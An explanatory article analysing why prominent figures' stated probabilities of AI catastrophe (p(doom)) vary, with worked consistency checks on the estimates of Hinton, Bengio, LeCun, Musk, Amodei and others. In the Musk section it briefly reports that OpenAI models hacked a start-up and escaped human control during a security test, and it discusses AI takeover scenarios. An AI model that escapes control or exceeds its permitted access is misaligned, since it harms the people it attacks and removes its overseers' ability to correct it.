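# Why prominent people's stated odds of AI catastrophe differ from one interview to the next

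## What a p(doom) figure is, and when two figures conflict

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. AI researchers have exchanged these estimates for years. Most other people first heard of them in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. At the end of the month, 73% of respondents to a national survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

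Lawmakers and investors have read the figures as a safety warning, but to act sensibly on a risk given as 10% in one interview and 50% in the next, they need to know why it changed. Researchers who use the figures have the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under the risk of an AI catastrophe, takes its expert estimates from a table kept by the campaign group PauseAI and puts Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, at about 50%. Axios put Hinton at 10–20%, and an economist who used that figure instead would get a different result.

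### Where the term comes from

The usual candidate for the first use of "p(doom)" is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that hosted many early discussions of AI risk. Tyler thought the end of the world was probably the most often repeated wrong prediction in history, wondered why people so consistently set p(doom) too high, and suggested that some of them wanted attention. Tyler used the term again in 2010, when warning readers not to get their p(doom) from an organisation that was asking for money to prevent that doom.

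How the term got from there to AI researchers is unclear. The safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion in late 2021, and may have come up with it independently. It spread in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two founders of modern machine learning, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. By December 2023, The New York Times was covering p(doom) as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. In October 2026, the economist and columnist Tim Harford still described it as "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

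### What the number expresses

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person expects an outcome. It can't come from counting past cases, as a surgeon's 2% failure rate for an operation usually does, because there are no AI extinctions to count. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer from the AISafety.info project, compares it to watching a match between two teams that have never played each other. A spectator can still give team A a 20% chance of winning, which means they would consider $20 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if team A wins.

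*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, finds no standard method for calculating a p(doom). Each figure rests on one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to make that AI do what people intend, and how well governments will cope. According to the AISafety.info explainer, the figure can also change with whatever the person is thinking about that day, even without new information.

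Numbers are still more informative than words. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she answered as an optimist. Asked whether that meant 0%, she said no, "more like 15%", a figure few listeners would have guessed from the word "optimist".

The rules of probability allow Khan's subjective probability of catastrophe to be 1%, 15% or 50%, but they require it to be consistent with Khan's other probabilities. Someone who gives catastrophe a 15% chance, for example, has to give its absence 85%. We can therefore call two of a person's figures inconsistent even when nobody knows the right answer to either question.

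### The five parts of an estimate

A bare "20%" leaves out most of the estimate. According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasts, wants forecasters to define an event well enough to check and to set a deadline. A p(doom) needs both, along with the assumptions behind it, the date it was given, and some sign of whether it is the person's own view or one adjusted for what other people think.

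People who state a p(doom) differ most in which event they mean. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, uses doom to mean human extinction. The usual meaning in *The AI Risk Spectrum* also includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Many researchers instead refer to existential catastrophe, which covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others refer to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, whether or not people die. Some phrases don't specify which outcomes count. Benthall (2026) takes the title *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from the researcher Samuel Marks and reasonably asks what the similarly bad outcomes would be. People also differ on which causes count. Some include only AI systems that act against human wishes, while others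 also include people who use AI as a weapon.

A reader's comment on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) shows how different definitions of doom can confuse a conversation. Alice thinks humanity will very probably lose control to AI, and gives a p(doom) of 90%. Bob puts the chance of losing control at 95%, but he takes doom to mean that everybody dies, so he gives a p(doom) of 5%. They think they disagree about the danger, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which is over Bob's view that losing control is an acceptable tradeoff.

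The time horizon is the period that the probability covers. King found people using p(doom) for the chance that AI kills everyone in the next five to ten years and also for the chance over 80 to 200 years. He reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any point in the future. Horizons can easily change in reporting. Shendruk quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", which, counted from September 2026, means by 2036, but a few lines later changes this to "by 2030".

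Many of these figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing assuming that another happens. The most common assumption is that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Someone who thinks superintelligence would very likely be fatal can still give a low overall figure if they doubt that anyone will build it this century. A less obvious assumption is about what people will do. One speaker may give the odds for a world that carries on as now, while another may have already allowed for governments stepping in.

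The date is the easiest part of a p(doom) figure to supply, but also the easiest to lose when somebody copies the number. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether two figures conflict or one is an update of the other.

A p(doom) figure can be either an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate. An independent impression is what someone would believe from their own reasoning, ignoring everyone else's. Suppose a researcher works through the arguments alone and arrives at 60%, then notices that several equally clever and well-informed colleagues say 5%. Some of them may have seen something the researcher missed, so the researcher settles on 25% as an all-things-considered estimate. An interviewer who asks "What's your p(doom)?" that afternoon may get either number, and both would be sincere answers.

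Public statements seldom have all five parts. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is more careful than most and defines the event as extinction by AI before mentioning any probability. Yet his example, a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, has only an event and a horizon. A full version might read, "As of October 2026, on my own reasoning and without assuming that superintelligence arrives, I put the chance that AI kills every human being by the end of 2031 at 30%."

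### When two figures conflict

Take one speaker who gives two figures for the same event, with the same horizon, the same assumptions and the same kind of view behind them. If the speaker gives both on the same day, and they differ by more than rounding, they conflict. The speaker has two prices for one ticket. (When two different speakers give different figures, that is ordinary disagreement, and neither need have made a mistake.)

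Two figures given years apart may not conflict, because the speaker may have updated, meaning changed the probability in response to new evidence or arguments. Any good forecaster sometimes does this. But the gap in time alone does not show that the speaker learned anything in between.

Figures for different events conflict only if they break a rule of probability. The most important rule here is that if one event always involves another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. The chance of extinction by AI therefore cannot exceed the chance of an AI catastrophe, if extinction counts as one. The same rule applies to deadlines, because anything that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2100. The figure for 2100 must therefore be at least as high as the figure for 2036.

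Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, at 8.5% by 2050. The three figures are far apart but consistent, because the second covers a longer period than the first and the third includes causes other than AI.

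Conditional figures obey a related rule. The overall chance of catastrophe can never be lower than the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, if superintelligence)

A hypothetical speaker gives three interviews in one afternoon in 2026. She reports her own independent impression each time, and the headlines give her odds of AI catastrophe as 5%, 20% and 50%.

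| Headline | Event | Time horizon | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AI causes human extinction | by 2036 | none |
| 20% | AI causes an existential catastrophe | by 2100 | none |
| 50% | AI causes an existential catastrophe | by 2100 | someone builds superintelligence by 2100 |

Her three headline figures are consistent, because they can all describe the same 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them, nobody builds superintelligence this century and AI causes no catastrophe. In the other 40, somebody does, and 20 of those end in existential catastrophe. Her second figure is those 20 out of all 100 futures, and her third is the same 20 out of the 40 with superintelligence. Her first figure is 5 out of 100, because it counts only the futures in which everyone is dead by 2036. In the other 15 catastrophes, extinction comes later, or people survive with their prospects permanently ruined.

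Now suppose she gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance, and existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes extinction, a 5% chance. These figures contradict each other, because if 20 of 100 possible futures contain extinction, at least 20 contain an existential catastrophe. Anyone trading with her at prices that match her odds could take her money. They would sell her, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes extinction, and buy from her, for $5, a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes any existential catastrophe. If AI causes extinction, the two payouts cancel and she loses $15. If it causes some other existential catastrophe, she also owes $100 and loses $115. If there is no catastrophe, neither ticket pays and she loses $15. She loses money in every case, and she can work this out without knowing anything about AI.

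A conflict can also stay hidden if no interviewer asks for the number that connects two figures. Suppose the woman in the table says in a fourth interview that she thinks superintelligence by 2100 is 80% likely. Half of 80 is 40, so her overall figure should be at least 40%, but she said 20%. The second and third headlines were consistent until she gave the 80% figure.

A person's figures may differ for several reasons, each of which would leave different evidence. The person may have been answering different questions, in which case the full wording of each answer should show it. If they changed their mind, they should have a reason, and their later figures should stay near the new number. If they adjust the figure to suit the audience or an interest in the outcome, they will tend to give higher numbers to some audiences than to others at around the same time. If they make up a number whenever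 an interviewer insists on one, the figures will scatter with no particular direction. Sometimes the person was consistent, but a reporter or the compiler of a published table of many people's figures left out a condition or a date.

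## What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have said

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's AI. They have much the same expertise but disagree about the danger. Hinton usually puts the odds of catastrophe at 10–20%. Bengio once said about 20%, and LeCun has answered with comparisons to asteroids and nuclear war.

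### Hinton's answers since 2023

Hinton left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the risks of AI, and has given his odds of catastrophe many times since. Every number he has given as his considered view since June 2024 has been between 10% and 20%. The outcome he is estimating and the time horizon have varied much more.

| Date and venue | Hinton's answer | Event | Time horizon | What changed |
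|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent" | AI wipes out humanity | none | first answer |
| 2023 | about 10% | catastrophic outcome or extinction (accounts differ) | 30 years in one account | he gives a number |
| June 2024, METR question session | "more than 50%" on his own reasoning, "sort of 10 to 20%" after weighing other views | the "existential threat" | none | he separates two kinds of estimate |
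| December 2024, BBC Radio 4's Today | "Not really, 10 to 20" | extinction | 30 years | event and horizon |
| April 2025, CBS | "sort of 10% to 20%" | AI takeover | none | event and horizon |
| July 2025, AI for Good summit | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | event and horizon |
| August 2025, Ai4 conference | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | none | event and horizon, perhaps also the assumption |
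| 12 August 2026, CNN | such estimates are "a wild guess" | none | none | no new estimate |
| 9 September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | ten years | horizon |
| 13 October 2026, The Guardian | 10–20%, as a sign of serious risk | AI wipes out humanity | coming decades | horizon, and the purpose of the number |
| November 2026, Channel 4 News | "a significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | none | he drops the number |

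Hinton's first answer was close to a refusal. The CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity" and told him he could laugh the question off. He laughed, gave a range that ruled nothing out, and added that the outcome was "not inconceivable". News articles quoted those two words without the context, so somebody posted the exchange on a discussion forum as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

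In 2023 Hinton gave odds of about 10%, but accounts differ on which event he meant. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese column about his quarrel with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives the figure as the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024) gives it as the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Both could be right only if Hinton thought that nearly every AI catastrophe would wipe out humanity within that time. It seems more likely that one of the accounts misstated which event he meant.

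Hinton has also called the chance of a good outcome "kinda 50-50". This differs from a p(doom) of 50%, because the other half would include futures that are bad without being catastrophic. For example, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, recounts Hinton's prediction of mass unemployment alongside soaring profits, which might not be a good outcome even if everyone survived.

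### Hinton's two figures of June 2024

Hinton gave the most informative answer in the table to METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%", he said, but he avoids saying so because other people think it is lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he came to "sort of 10 to 20%". He added that humanity had a good chance of surviving but had better think very hard about how.

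Hinton gave two figures within a few sentences. The first is his independent impression and the second is his all-things-considered estimate, so they don't conflict. The difference between them may also explain why *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as about 50% while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives it as 10–20%.

The gap between them gives an idea of how much he defers to other people. Suppose his own reasoning gives 55% and the people he knows average 5% (both numbers are invented, though the first fits what he said). If he simply takes a weighted average and ends up at 15%, his own reasoning gets a fifth of the weight and everyone else's gets four fifths:

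0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

Hinton defers heavily to others for someone who helped to invent the technology. His usual figure of 10–20% could rise or fall because his friends had changed their minds, even if he had learned nothing new about AI himself. Anyone who cites it as a great scientist's independent judgement is largely citing the views of the people he talks to.

### Hinton in December 2024 and 2025

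Six months later, BBC Radio 4's Today programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10 to 20", he replied. Sajid Javid, the guest editor and a former British finance minister, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up. "If anything", said Hinton, adding that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

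He had already given METR the 10–20% figure in June, though headlines treated it as a revision. If he did move up from 10%, he did so at least six months before the broadcast. The reason he gave, that nobody has dealt with anything smarter than a human being, doesn't suggest a recent change of mind either, since it was just as true in 2023, when he was saying 10%.

Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* did give a time frame, reporting the warning as one about human extinction within the next 30 years, which from December 2024 means by the end of 2054. A year and a half later, Lichtenberg still writes that Hinton believes there is a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years, though not as a quotation from the talk that the article covers. Counted from June 2026, that period ends in 2056.

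In 2025 Hinton gave nearly the same odds for three different events. In April he told CBS there was a 10–20% chance that AI systems "will take over". In July, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. In August, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*.

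Giving all three events the same odds breaks no rule of probability, and it makes sense if Hinton thinks a catastrophe would most likely be an AI takeover, after which the AI systems would get rid of us. But a takeover could leave people alive, and a catastrophe could stop well short of a takeover, so someone who estimated each separately would probably arrive at three different numbers. Hinton seems to use one number for things going terribly wrong, whichever version is under discussion.

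He has been open about how rough that number is. Fortune quotes him calling the April figure a "wild guess", and in Geneva he said that all such numbers were "just gut feelings". When he told CNN in August 2026 that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess", he was repeating a caveat he had given for more than a year, not backing away from his earlier figures.

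He does think the guesses have limits. In the April interview he said that the chance of AI getting much smarter than people and taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. (LeCun's comparisons suggest that he does not.)

In August 2025, Fortune added a condition to the 10–20%, describing it as the chance of AI wiping out humans after somebody develops superintelligence. If Hinton meant it that way, his overall figure could be lower, because superintelligence might never arrive. Someone who gave superintelligence an even chance of arriving could have an overall figure as low as 5–10%.

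For Hinton the difference is probably small. He said that month that "a reasonable bet" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, was between five and 20 years away, according to a CNN report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). If he thought superintelligence 90% likely, a conditional 10–20% would contribute 9–18 percentage points to his overall figure, which is too close to 10–20% to tell apart in an interview.

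### Hinton in 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became news, Victoria Derbyshire of BBC Newsnight asked Hinton about the claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes his answer: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be silly to say 1%.

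Derbyshire took the event, the time horizon and the number from Anthropic's researchers, and Hinton had only to say whether they were reasonable. Someone whose own estimate is 7% or 20% could call 10% reasonable. Some reports say he put the risk above 10%, which is a little more than he said.

If we do take 10% as his estimate, the number is at the bottom of his usual range, but it covers ten years instead of 30. Had he spread his earlier 10–20% evenly over 30 years, the first ten would have contained only about 3.5–7%. And a risk of 10% per decade, if it continued, would add up to 27% over three decades:

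1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271

By this reckoning Hinton had become more worried while his number stayed where it was.

Another reading fits Hinton's other remarks better. He thinks the danger comes when AI gets smarter than people, and he doesn't talk as though the risk were the same every year. If he now expects that moment sooner than he used to, most of the 10–20% risk also comes sooner, but the total need not change.

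His comments on timing support this. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account of his Newsnight interview, reports that he used to think of a window of 30 to 50 years, later cut it to 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten or even less. It presents the window as the time until a catastrophe, but in the CNN report from August 2025, 30 to 50 years was his old estimate for the arrival of AGI. So he had probably changed his mind about when AI will overtake people, not about how likely it is to kill them once it has.

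By 13 October, when The Guardian published an interview with him, Hinton was back to 10–20% over the coming decades. Huang had complained the month before that the figure had no basis in science. According to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. DoNews reports that he also said he gives a number to show that the risk is serious, and that we don't know how serious.

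The bus comparison works equally well at 5% or 20%, so Hinton doesn't need a precise or up-to-date number to make it. According to the same column, he thinks that AI is improving itself faster than anyone imagined and that this makes extinction more likely, yet his range was the one he had given METR more than two years earlier. But his argument still depends on a vague prediction that the risk from AI is far bigger than the tiny chance of a fatal crash that people knowingly accept when they get on a bus.

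In November, Kennedy (2026), in Channel 4 News's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind. He replied that there was "a significant chance of that", but stressed that people could still do a lot to prevent it. He gave no figure in the published exchange about extinction. The same month, the headline of TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quoted him wondering whether it would have been better never to develop AI. That is a judgement about whether the benefits are worth the risk, and someone could make it with a p(doom) of 2% or 60%.

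### Bengio

Bengio's best-known figure comes from an interview with Australia's ABC News in July 2023: "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." ABC reported two of the several inputs he used to work it out: a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

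If the second probability assumes that the first event happens, the two multiply to more than 25%, already above the 20% he gave. A longer horizon would widen the gap, because human-level AI could also arrive after the first decade and cause a catastrophe then.

A third input, the chance that an attempt to turn AI against humanity fails, could explain the gap. If the second input is just over 50%, the first two multiply to just over 25%, and a one-in-five chance of fending off the attack brings the total down to about 20%. If the second input is 80%, the first two multiply to 40%, and an even chance of fending off the attack brings that down to 20%. ABC didn't present its two inputs as the full list, so Bengio's arithmetic may well have been sound.

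The 20% estimate also covers futures in which AI doesn't reach human level within the decade. If those are half of all futures and carry none of the danger, the chance of catastrophe in the other half is 40%. A reader who already assumed that AI would reach human level within the decade should have taken 40% as the estimate from the same interview.

By October 2025 Bengio was using an argument that doesn't need an estimate. He told the Wall Street Journal that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it was unacceptable. Someone who accepts this will want the same precautions whether the chance is 1%, 20% or 50%. The 1% is a level of risk he refuses to tolerate, not his p(doom).

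In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that he had become much more optimistic over the previous year. He credited research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to design AI that has no goals of its own. This would be a good reason to lower a p(doom), but without a new figure nobody can say how far his has fallen, or whether it was still 20% when the year began.

His optimism was also about whether researchers can build safe AI, which companies would still have to choose to use. In October 2026, Constantin reports, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global body to write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and to track any that escape. Signing that call is compatible with being more hopeful about the science than before.

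### LeCun

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and has since founded AMI Labs. His best-known answers contain no percentage. By April 2024 he had said that AI doom was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. That October he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI soon becoming powerful enough to threaten us was "complete B.S." In September 2026 Axios reported that he considers any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

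If LeCun thinks AI doom is less likely than some other disaster, his p(doom) has to be lower than the probability he gives that disaster over the same period. The comparison gives only this upper limit, and how much a listener learns from it depends on how well anyone knows the probability of the other disaster.

Scientists know the odds of an asteroid strike fairly well. An asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any given century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. Taken literally, LeCun's comparison puts his p(doom) for the next century below that. At least one published list gives it as below 0.01% and cites the asteroid comparison as the explanation, but that limit is a hundred times too high.

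The comparison with nuclear war is less helpful, because there has never been an all-out nuclear war and its probability is also a matter of judgement. Someone who gives it a 10% chance this century could call AI doom "a lot less likely" and mean 1%, which is ten thousand times the limit implied by the asteroid comparison. LeCun's two comparisons are consistent, since anything below one in a million is below both limits, but someone fairly worried about AI could also have made the nuclear one.

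LeCun may not have meant either one literally. People often mention asteroids as an example of something not worth worrying about, and few look up the impact rate first. If so, LeCun uses the asteroid as Hinton uses the bus, to tell listeners how seriously to take the risk without basing that on much of an estimate.

LeCun has long held that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build guardrails into the systems that do. If he is right on both counts, there is much less to fear. But to put the odds of catastrophe below one in a million, he would have to be almost certain of both claims. If he allowed a 1% chance that he was wrong, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case, his p(doom) would be at least 0.1%, a thousand times the chance of the asteroid.

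## What the heads of AI companies have said

The heads of companies trying to build AI more capable than people give different odds of disaster. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, usually says 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, of Anthropic, has gone as high as 25%. Sam Altman, of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, will only say that the odds are above zero. Both take the danger seriously, and in May 2023 they and Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

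### Musk since 2023

Musk sometimes gives the chance of a bad outcome, sometimes the chance of a good one, and sometimes both.

| Date and venue | Musk's answer | Event | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, Joe Rogan's podcast | most likely, but not guaranteed | a "good outcome" | none |
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | none |
| September 2024, All-In podcast | 80% and 20% | prosperity and "human annihilation" | none |
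| October 2024, investment summit in Riyadh | "10 to 20 per cent" | AI "goes bad" | none |
| February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | 80% and 20% | a good outcome and annihilation | none |
| March 2025, Ted Cruz's podcast | "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent" | killer robots annihilate humanity | five to ten years |
| July 2025, launch of Grok 4 | "Most likely it'll be good" | a good outcome | none |
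| July 2026, The Economist | does not dispute 10–20% | killer robots end humanity | none |
| September 2026, China Media Group | 90% and 10% | a favourable and a negative scenario | none |
| October 2026, The Builders podcast | some probability | AI is an existential threat | none |
| 1 December 2026, Tablet magazine | "not zero" | runaway superintelligence kills everyone, or nearly everyone | none |

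Musk seems to have taken his estimate from Hinton. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, he said of AI that there was "some chance that it will end humanity", and that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20%. Windows Central noted that he didn't explain how he had reached the figure. Three months later, Hinton told METR that he had reached his own 10–20% by giving weight to other people's opinions. Treating the two estimates as independent therefore partly counts the same opinion twice.

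In September 2024 Musk predicted an 80% chance of prosperity and a 20% chance of annihilation, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). These add up to 100%, so taken literally they leave no room for a future in which AI makes life worse for most people but kills few of them. The next month, in Riyadh, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%, which ought to include some of those futures. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* (2024) points out that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time.

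Musk's answers without numbers are harder to compare. In 2023 he told Rogan that a good outcome was "most likely", according to the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk still thought so in July 2025, and that he added he would want to be around to see a bad outcome. By then he had been putting the odds of catastrophe at 10–20% for over a year. An outcome can be the most likely one at 55% or at 95%, so these remarks give no reason to think he had changed his mind.

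The only time horizon in the table comes from Musk's interview with Cruz, a US senator. Damian Reilly, writing in The Spectator that week, quoted Musk's answer about killer robots, "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", and his time horizon of five to ten years. Counted from the interview, that period ends between 2030 and 2035. Musk halved his estimate within a sentence, so he can't attach much importance to the difference between 10% and 20%.

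Cruz repeated the figure on the talk show The View on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation became news. The estimate was almost 18 months old by then, although TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) dated the podcast to January, which would have made the estimate eight months old.

### Musk's rocket and his chimpanzees

In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Musk whether the odds of killer robots ending humanity were still 10–20%. He didn't deny it, according to Wallstreetcn's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of exploding and killing him. He said he would, and added that all we can do is make the bad outcome less likely.

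Hinton thinks nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Musk would board a rocket with up to twice that chance, so the two men can agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about what to do. But the rocket is a poor comparison for AI, because most of the people AI might kill haven't chosen to take the risk, as a rocket passenger has. Musk replies that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and would rather have some influence over it.

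In the same interview, Musk said he expected AI to overtake human intelligence in about five years and thought it unlikely that people would still be in control in ten. "Unlikely" presumably means less than 50%, so he gives AI a better than even chance of taking over by 2036. If every AI takeover counts as a catastrophe, his p(doom) is above 50%, rather than 10–20%.

Musk himself doesn't count it that way. In the interview he still thought the most likely result was enormous benefits for everybody. Suppose he also stands by his 80% chance of a good outcome. The chance that AI takes over and the outcome is good must then be more than:

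50% + 80% − 100% = 30%

Musk's odds therefore imply at least a 30% chance that AI is in charge and he is content with the result. He described such a future in October, when his biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him for The Builders. In TMTPost's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈：人类未来还能控制 AI 吗？* (2026), he compares people under superintelligence to chimpanzees, which humans mostly leave to live in their own habitat. He would like people to stay in control, but he doubts that they could give orders to something a million times more intelligent.

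Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reports that in the September 2026 interview with China Media Group, Musk gave a favourable scenario about 90% and a negative one 10%, and said that even a 10% risk was too large to ignore. Two years earlier, he had given 80% and 20%. The lower risk figure does not show that he had changed his mind, because he had already offered both numbers to Cruz and gave no reason for becoming less worried.

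Musk recorded the Economist interview the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). The incident was some reason to become more worried, but two months later his estimate was at the bottom of his usual range. Either the incident didn't affect his estimate, or his estimate is too rough to reflect it.

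Musk told Isaacson a story that supports the second explanation. He had once asked two dinner guests for the probability that we live in a computer simulation. A physicist said 0% and a computer scientist said 100%, so Musk settled on about 50%. Averaging two opinions is reasonable when you have none of your own, but new evidence won't change the average unless it first changes the guests' opinions.

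Musk's latest answer is that the chance of a runaway superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity is "not zero". Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reports that Tablet had asked him what stage civilisation had reached, not for odds, and he brought up AI along with natural disasters and nuclear war. He had also said "The chance is not zero" in Riyadh, immediately after giving 10–20%, so the phrase doesn't show that he has lowered his estimate.

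### Amodei and Mann

Amodei gave his 10–25% estimate in an October 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. In the chapter "Probability of AI Catastrophe", he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation in that range. His estimate combined the risks of the AI itself going wrong, people or states misusing it, AI provoking conflict between them, and society failing to cope. He added that this left a 75–90% chance of things going fine.

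Amodei's range therefore covers many outcomes besides extinction, such as a war that AI helped to start, which could wreck civilisation and still leave billions of people alive. The next day the podcaster Liron Shapira posted the range on Twitter as "Dario Amodei's P(doom)", without saying what event it described. An older copy of one compiled list, on PrivacyTools, cites Shapira's post as its source for Amodei, so a reader who checked the source would still not have learned what the 10–25% referred to.

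In September 2025 Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage in Washington. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's 25% was for a vaguer outcome that he had chosen himself.

The wording of Amodei's 2025 estimate gives little reason to think he had moved to the top of his 2023 range of 10% to 25%. Things can go "really, really badly" without going wrong on the scale of a civilisation, for example if AI put most people out of work and governments did nothing to help them. If the 2025 event is the broader one, its 25% is an upper limit on the odds of the 2023 event, which could still be anywhere in that range. Amodei's odds of 25% and 75%, like Musk's 80% and 20%, also leave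 out all the futures between good and bad. He was probably dividing the future into those two outcomes and using the round number he remembered.

His next major statement, a long essay about powerful AI published in January 2026, gave a warning instead of a percentage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he saw a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. This is close to the event he had described in 2023, and it states a condition that the 25% alone leaves out. In September 2026 Axios was still quoting the 25% in an article about the odds of extinction, while another of its articles that week used 10–25%.

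Ben Mann, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, gave a lower range on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, putting the chance of an existential or otherwise extremely bad outcome from AI at 0–10%. He presumably meant "at most 10%", since someone who thinks the chance might be 5% can't also think the outcome impossible. Mann's range and Amodei's overlap only at 10%. Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction alone at more than 10% within a decade. Anthropic therefore has no single p(doom), although people outside the company often quote one of these three estimates as if it did.

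### Altman

Altman's most quoted remark on the subject is from 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. At an Airbnb conference, he said that "AI will probably lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The blog post *On AI Doom* lists this remark alongside Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% as evidence of what leading figures believe.

If he meant it literally, "probably" would put his p(doom) above 50%. But the remark is phrased as a joke, and he had written more carefully on his blog a few months earlier, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the next sentence he said that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He was ranking AI first for how bad it could be, which is consistent with a p(doom) as low as 2%.

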